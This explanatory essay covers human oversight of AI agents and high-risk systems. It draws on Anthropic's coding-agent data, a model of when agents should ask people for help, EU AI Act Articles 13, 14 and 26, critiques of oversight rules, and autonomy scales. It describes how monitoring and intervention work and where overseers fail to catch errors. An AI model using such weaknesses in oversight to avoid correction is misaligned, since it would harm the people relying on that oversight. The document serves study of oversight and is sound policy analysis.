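Anthropic points out that software suits this approach unusually well because developers can run it, compare versions and review it before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking a piece of work may take as much expertise as producing it. Software also accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's study of its business customers, so the habits of experienced coders may be a poor guide to how people will supervise agents elsewhere. Anthropic nevertheless advises regulators not to require human approval of every action, and to ask instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The advice against requiring approval fits the evidence on permission requests.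 But a company could easily claim that people can monitor and intervene because it has given them a stop button, even if they don't know when to use it.

### When an agent should ask for help

An agent can reduce the need for monitoring by asking when it is unsure. Claude Code stops to ask more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

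Each question also takes someone's time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Tomašev and colleagues compare this problem to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise well. Nobody has yet established the equivalent number for agents.

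In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person. Each agent has a separate task and lacks one piece of information. One might be building a daily sales report without knowing which time zone defines a business day, while another needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the answer, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

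Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is in the records, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

*q*(*k*) = *p* *α* (1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup> / [1 − *p* + *p* (1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup>]

If *p* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21%, after two to 14% and after three to 8%. At some point, asking is a better choice than searching again.

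Wang and colleagues show that the most uncertain agent should not always be the first to ask a person for help. Searching for an answer takes up an agent's time, whereas an agent that asks can do other work while it waits for a reply. An agent with plenty of other work may therefore do better to ask early, even if it has a fair chance of finding the answer itself. An agent with nothing else to do loses less by searching.

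Which question the person should answer also depends on all the questions waiting, so no rule that scores each agent separately can always be right. Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Its average cost was 18–31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The method also had the lowest average cost when language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks.

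The method needs good estimates of *p* and *α*, which the model takes as known. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly. The experiment with the testers makes this doubtful, because people who have already dealt with 50 requests may give worse answers to the next one. In a more realistic model, accuracy would fall as questions accumulate, so agents would ask less often.

The model also assumes that an agent knows what information it is missing. If an agent assumes that a business day ends at midnight in its own time zone, and doesn't notice that there was a choice, it won't ask anyone. The person can catch that error only if they know enough about the sales report to see that the figures are wrong.

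## The European AI Act: what a human overseer must understand

Anthropic could decide for itself which actions of its coding agent need a person's approval. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, partly settles that question for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. It requires human oversight of these systems and sets out what the overseers must be able to understand and do.

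### Which systems, and from when

Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

The oversight duties do not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using hiring software from 2026 indefinitely without the duties applying, as long as nobody redesigned it. This gives vendors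 a reason not to redesign old systems, even if they become less accurate as the job market changes.

The EU attributed the delay partly to missing technical standards. Regulators will presume that a company following these standards complies with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. Until they finish, companies have little beyond the Act's wording to help them judge how much an overseer must understand.

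### Article 14, clause by clause

*Article 14* begins by requiring the provider, the company that develops the AI system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's official online text shows no amendments to the oversight duties as of 27 July 2026.

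Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this takes |
|---|---|
| Understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Its error record, and signs that the record no longer holds |
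| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Knowledge of one's own behaviour |
| Interpret its output correctly | What a score or label means, and perhaps the reasons for it |
| Decide not to use it, or override its output | Whether this particular output is wrong |
| Intervene, or stop it safely | What it is doing now, and who will do the work afterwards |

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate" and concern what the overseer is able to do. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

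Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine, is the only cognitive bias the Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier found no explanation for this in the Act's legislative history. They also argue that the Act's division of responsibility between provider and deployer does not match the causes of the bias. For example, the provider must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but a recruiter with 30 seconds per application may over-rely on software because of a workload the employer set. Being aware of a bias also doesn't guarantee that someone can resist it.

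The last clause covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires a person to check every result before anyone acts on it. European or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

A second checker helps less if both people make the same mistakes. Suppose each person wrongly accepts 60% of false matches. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept 36% of them. If the same resemblance misleads both people, they could both accept close to 60%.

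### Behaviour or reasons

Most of the information that the provider must give the deployer is about the system's behaviour. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover the system's performance on particular groups of people and the data used to train and test it. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system can't do this could apparently still comply.

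The more natural reading of the Act is that it requires overseers to understand how a system behaves, and treats the reasons for its outputs as help in interpreting them. This fits the experiments in which explanations made people more willing to agree with an AI without helping them find its mistakes. One recital in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, could suggest a stricter requirement, because it states that deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works as well as its strengths and limitations. But recitals only guide the interpretation of a law, and knowing how a system works need not mean knowing why it gave each output.

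An overseer needs knowledge of the task as well as instructions to tell whether a particular output is wrong. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

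Judging by the July text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the 2026 amendments did not change the duty to assign competent overseers. They did weaken a more general duty, so organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff have enough AI literacy, only to take measures that support its development.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person has the competence or the time to use it.

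These three articles require the provider to report the system's accuracy, but they don't require anyone to report how accurate the overseer and the system are together. The chest X-ray experiment showed that this combined accuracy can be hard to predict from how accurate each is alone.

### Who would have to know what in hiring

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for ten jobs. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50.

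| Person | What they would need to know | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How well the software ranks applicants, for which jobs and groups, and what makes it worse | 13 |
| Head of recruitment | Whether those figures hold for this company's applicants, and whether the recruiter has the skill, time and authority to disagree | 26 |
| Recruiter | What a rank means, whom the software tends to misjudge, and how to override it | 14 |
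| Applicant | That the company is using the software | 26 |

The recruiter can easily reject a weak applicant whom the software ranked too high, but will miss a strong applicant whom it ranked too low, because the recruiter never opens that application.

Suppose the software marks down people who took several years off to care for children. Eight of the 80 applicants in this group are strong candidates, but all 80 rank outside the top 50. If the recruiter checks a random 50 of the 950 unread applications, about four will come from this group, and probably none of those four will be strong. Reading all 80 would expose the problem, but only someone who suspected that career breaks mattered would think to do that.

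That suspicion could come from the vendor's figures for different groups, if the vendor had tested this group, or from an explanation of what lowers an applicant's rank. Such an explanation is useful because the recruiter can use it to decide where to look for errors. The recruiter would still have to read the applications to find out whether the software was wrong.

A recruiter can easily stop the software, but reviewing 1,000 applications without it would take one person about 83 hours at five minutes each. While Article 14 gives the recruiter a way to stop the system, the company has to make sure that someone can then do the work.

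### The case against legally required oversight

The strongest criticism of such laws is that people can't do the supervising that the laws assign to them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies from around the world, including the draft AI Act. They took three approaches:

| Approach | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
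| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | An organisation can add a person who approves everything |
| Rely on human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms when they shouldn't |
| Require "meaningful" oversight | 7 | Nobody defines it, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

Much of the evidence comes from policing and the courts. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. Judges in several American jurisdictions erred in the other direction, frequently detaining defendants whom a risk-assessment algorithm had recommended for release. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

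Some regulators have suggested treating a decision as fully automated if the person almost always agrees with the algorithm. Green doubts that more overrides would help, because people tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases. The agreement rate is also a poor measure, as it was with approvals of a coding agent's commands.

Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable and shift the blame for them. Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the vendors had far more control than the detective over whether the police used such a system.

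Courts can make a similar mistake. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can't change a sentence, and if it can, it needs to be good enough for that purpose, whoever makes the final decision.

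This argument is persuasive about where responsibility should lie, but "unable" is too strong for people in general. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial also overruled their AI often, apparently without missing more cancers. People seem to oversee AI better when they have information the system lacks or can check its answer themselves.

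Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight". A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This goes further than Article 14, which requires conditions that make oversight possible but no evidence that it works. The proposal suits public agencies better than private employers, whose justifications a regulator or auditor would probably have to review.

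### People as a firewall

Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) are researchers in AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, they object to expecting people to act as a "firewall" against the AI's deficiencies. The AI processes more data than a person can, using a model the person doesn't understand. As it improves, its obvious mistakes disappear and the remaining ones are harder to spot. The researchers conclude that people are not suited to supervising such a system or to bearing responsibility for its recommendations.

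The argument is plausible, but it doesn't follow that a better AI makes the work less safe. Take these invented figures:

| | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Share the overseer catches | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Stronger AI | 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 |

The stronger AI is safer even though its overseer is much worse at catching errors. But the overseer now reviews 1,000 outputs and catches only one of the ten errors in them, and may be held responsible for the other nine. These figures support Zinsli and colleagues on responsibility, and the overseer's time would probably be better spent elsewhere.

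### Training and testing overseers

One reply is to train overseers to do the job better. Article 26 already requires training, but the evidence that it works is modest. According to Green, training reduces some forms of automation bias without eliminating it, and the bias can persist even when people are explicitly told to check the machine's output. The research Green cites for this dates from 1999 and 2010, so it may not tell us much about training people to oversee today's AI.

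Better evidence supports asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's decision, and Green cites experiments in which this helped. In the hiring example, the recruiter could judge some of the applications before seeing their ranks. This takes time, but it produces a record of where the recruiter and the algorithm disagree.

Some agencies require staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green lists this among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. The requirement might prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the algorithm the easier choice. Requiring reasons for a random sample of all decisions would avoid that bias.

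The company could test whether any of this works by planting known errors among the recruiter's ordinary work, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. If the recruiter caught 14 out of 20, the estimated rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 88%. A test of 20 errors is too imprecise to compare two good recruiters, but it would identify one who catches almost nothing. The test would take a while, because the planted errors should be about as rare as real ones to measure the recruiter's attention fairly.

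A test of this kind would give "competence" in Article 26 a definite meaning. It would also help with Green's objection, because a company whose overseers kept failing would know it couldn't rely on them to make the system safe.

### Giving people an active part

The other reply is to change the overseer's job. Article 14 mostly has the overseer react to what the system does, whereas Zinsli and colleagues want people to take part in the work. They also want designers to settle the human role before they design the interface, because a good interface doesn't help if nobody could perform the role.

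The method begins with an analysis of how people do the job now. Designers then propose functions for the AI and rate the work that would be left for people. Two of the criteria are whether people still regularly use the knowledge the job needs and whether they can still learn from experience.

They illustrate this with a fictional company that prepares quotations for heating and ventilation systems. If the AI analysed each building and wrote the requirements, the engineers would lose the knowledge they need to judge whether a proposed system suits the building. The designers therefore leave that analysis to the engineers. In the planning stage, the engineers propose systems and the AI lists evidence for and against each one. This keeps the engineers in practice, but it takes longer than automating the analysis would.

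*Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI that acts on its own. It proposes replacing one large system with many small ones, called primitives, each simple enough for a person to understand. People set the strategy and priorities and decide when to use each primitive.

To find suitable primitives, designers break a job into goals, tasks and subtasks. They start with the smallest subtasks and rate each on whether its purpose is clear, whether people can follow how it reaches its result, and whether it is a manageable size. If a subtask fails, they try the larger task that contains it.

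In railway control, identifying which trains a blocked section of track will affect in the next hour is a better candidate than "select the best rerouting strategy", which is a poor one because it combines several actions and trade-offs. A controller can see that the list of affected trains should include every train whose route crosses the section in that time, and can check it.

To understand a primitive, the controller has to know only what goes in, what kind of operation it performs and what should come out, not how its internal model works. This level of understanding is achievable, and it makes errors easier to find because the controller can check each step separately.

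The tasks that are hardest to divide into steps people can follow are those where AI is most useful, because nobody can write down their rules. Recognising a tumour is one such task. Finding affected trains hardly needs a learned component, since an engineer could write the rule. In hiring, one primitive could list applicants who hold a required licence and another could extract their years of experience, and the recruiter would decide how much each counts. But either a black box or the recruiter would probably still have to judge the quality of a designer's portfolio.

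Dettling and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet built or tested such a system. Their proposal has even less evidence behind it than the proposal to train and test overseers, which is itself weakly supported. Older research on automation, in which people lost skill and attention when they only monitored the system, offers some indirect support. But that research does not show whether controllers with a dozen primitives would make better decisions than controllers with one opaque system, or whether managing the primitives would overload them.

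Article 14 does not prevent a company from giving people an active role. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and activities when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

### Matching oversight to the AI's authority

The Act requires oversight to match a system's autonomy but doesn't define levels of autonomy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines three in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. At level 1, the AI assists a person. At level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, and the AI can make some decisions and carry them out. At level 3, the AI acts with little or no supervision.

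EASA expects more explanation for users as the AI moves from presenting information to recommending and making decisions. It also distinguishes the explanations that pilots or controllers need during operation from those that engineers and accident investigators need before or after it. The Act's rules for overseers are less precise because they don't separate these needs.

How much authority an AI system has is a reasonable guide to how much is at stake, but not to whether an explanation will help. That depends more on whether the explanation lets the person check the answer. When a system has the most authority, there may be no supervisor who could use an explanation, so the people who need one are those who certify the system and investigate its failures.

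The AI Act mostly doesn't apply directly to aircraft. But under the 2026 amendments, new EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including those on oversight. Regulators will therefore have to adapt Article 14's general duties to EASA's levels.

The most detailed questions about dividing the work come from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, offer a catalogue for developers and auditors, first published in German in 2021, when the Act was still a draft. It has four levels of autonomy:

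| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Makes every decision, with the AI's help | Decision support |
| Human in the loop | Operates the AI or confirms its work, and can step in at any time | Suggested names for faces in photos |
| Human on the loop | Mainly supervises, and can correct decisions afterwards | Spam filter |
| Human out of the loop | Decides only whether to use the AI and how to set it up | High-frequency trading |

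Developers have to choose a level and justify it. They also have to document the skills a supervisor needs, how users can recognise an error, and whether users could take over at short notice, both now and after years of relying on the system. For each situation that might require a shutdown, they must record who would shut the system down and how the organisation would cope without it. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that dependence on a system can make a shutdown practically impossible, in which case human supervision has little effect.

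These questions cover much of what Article 14 leaves open. But this part of the catalogue requires documents and processes, so a developer could answer every question well without testing whether a supervisor catches any errors.

The levels can also conceal how much the AI decides. The hiring software is nominally under human control, because it only ranks applicants and the recruiter chooses whom to interview. But the recruiter chooses among the top 50. The software has made the decision about the other 950, with no human in the loop unless the recruiter reads some of their applications.
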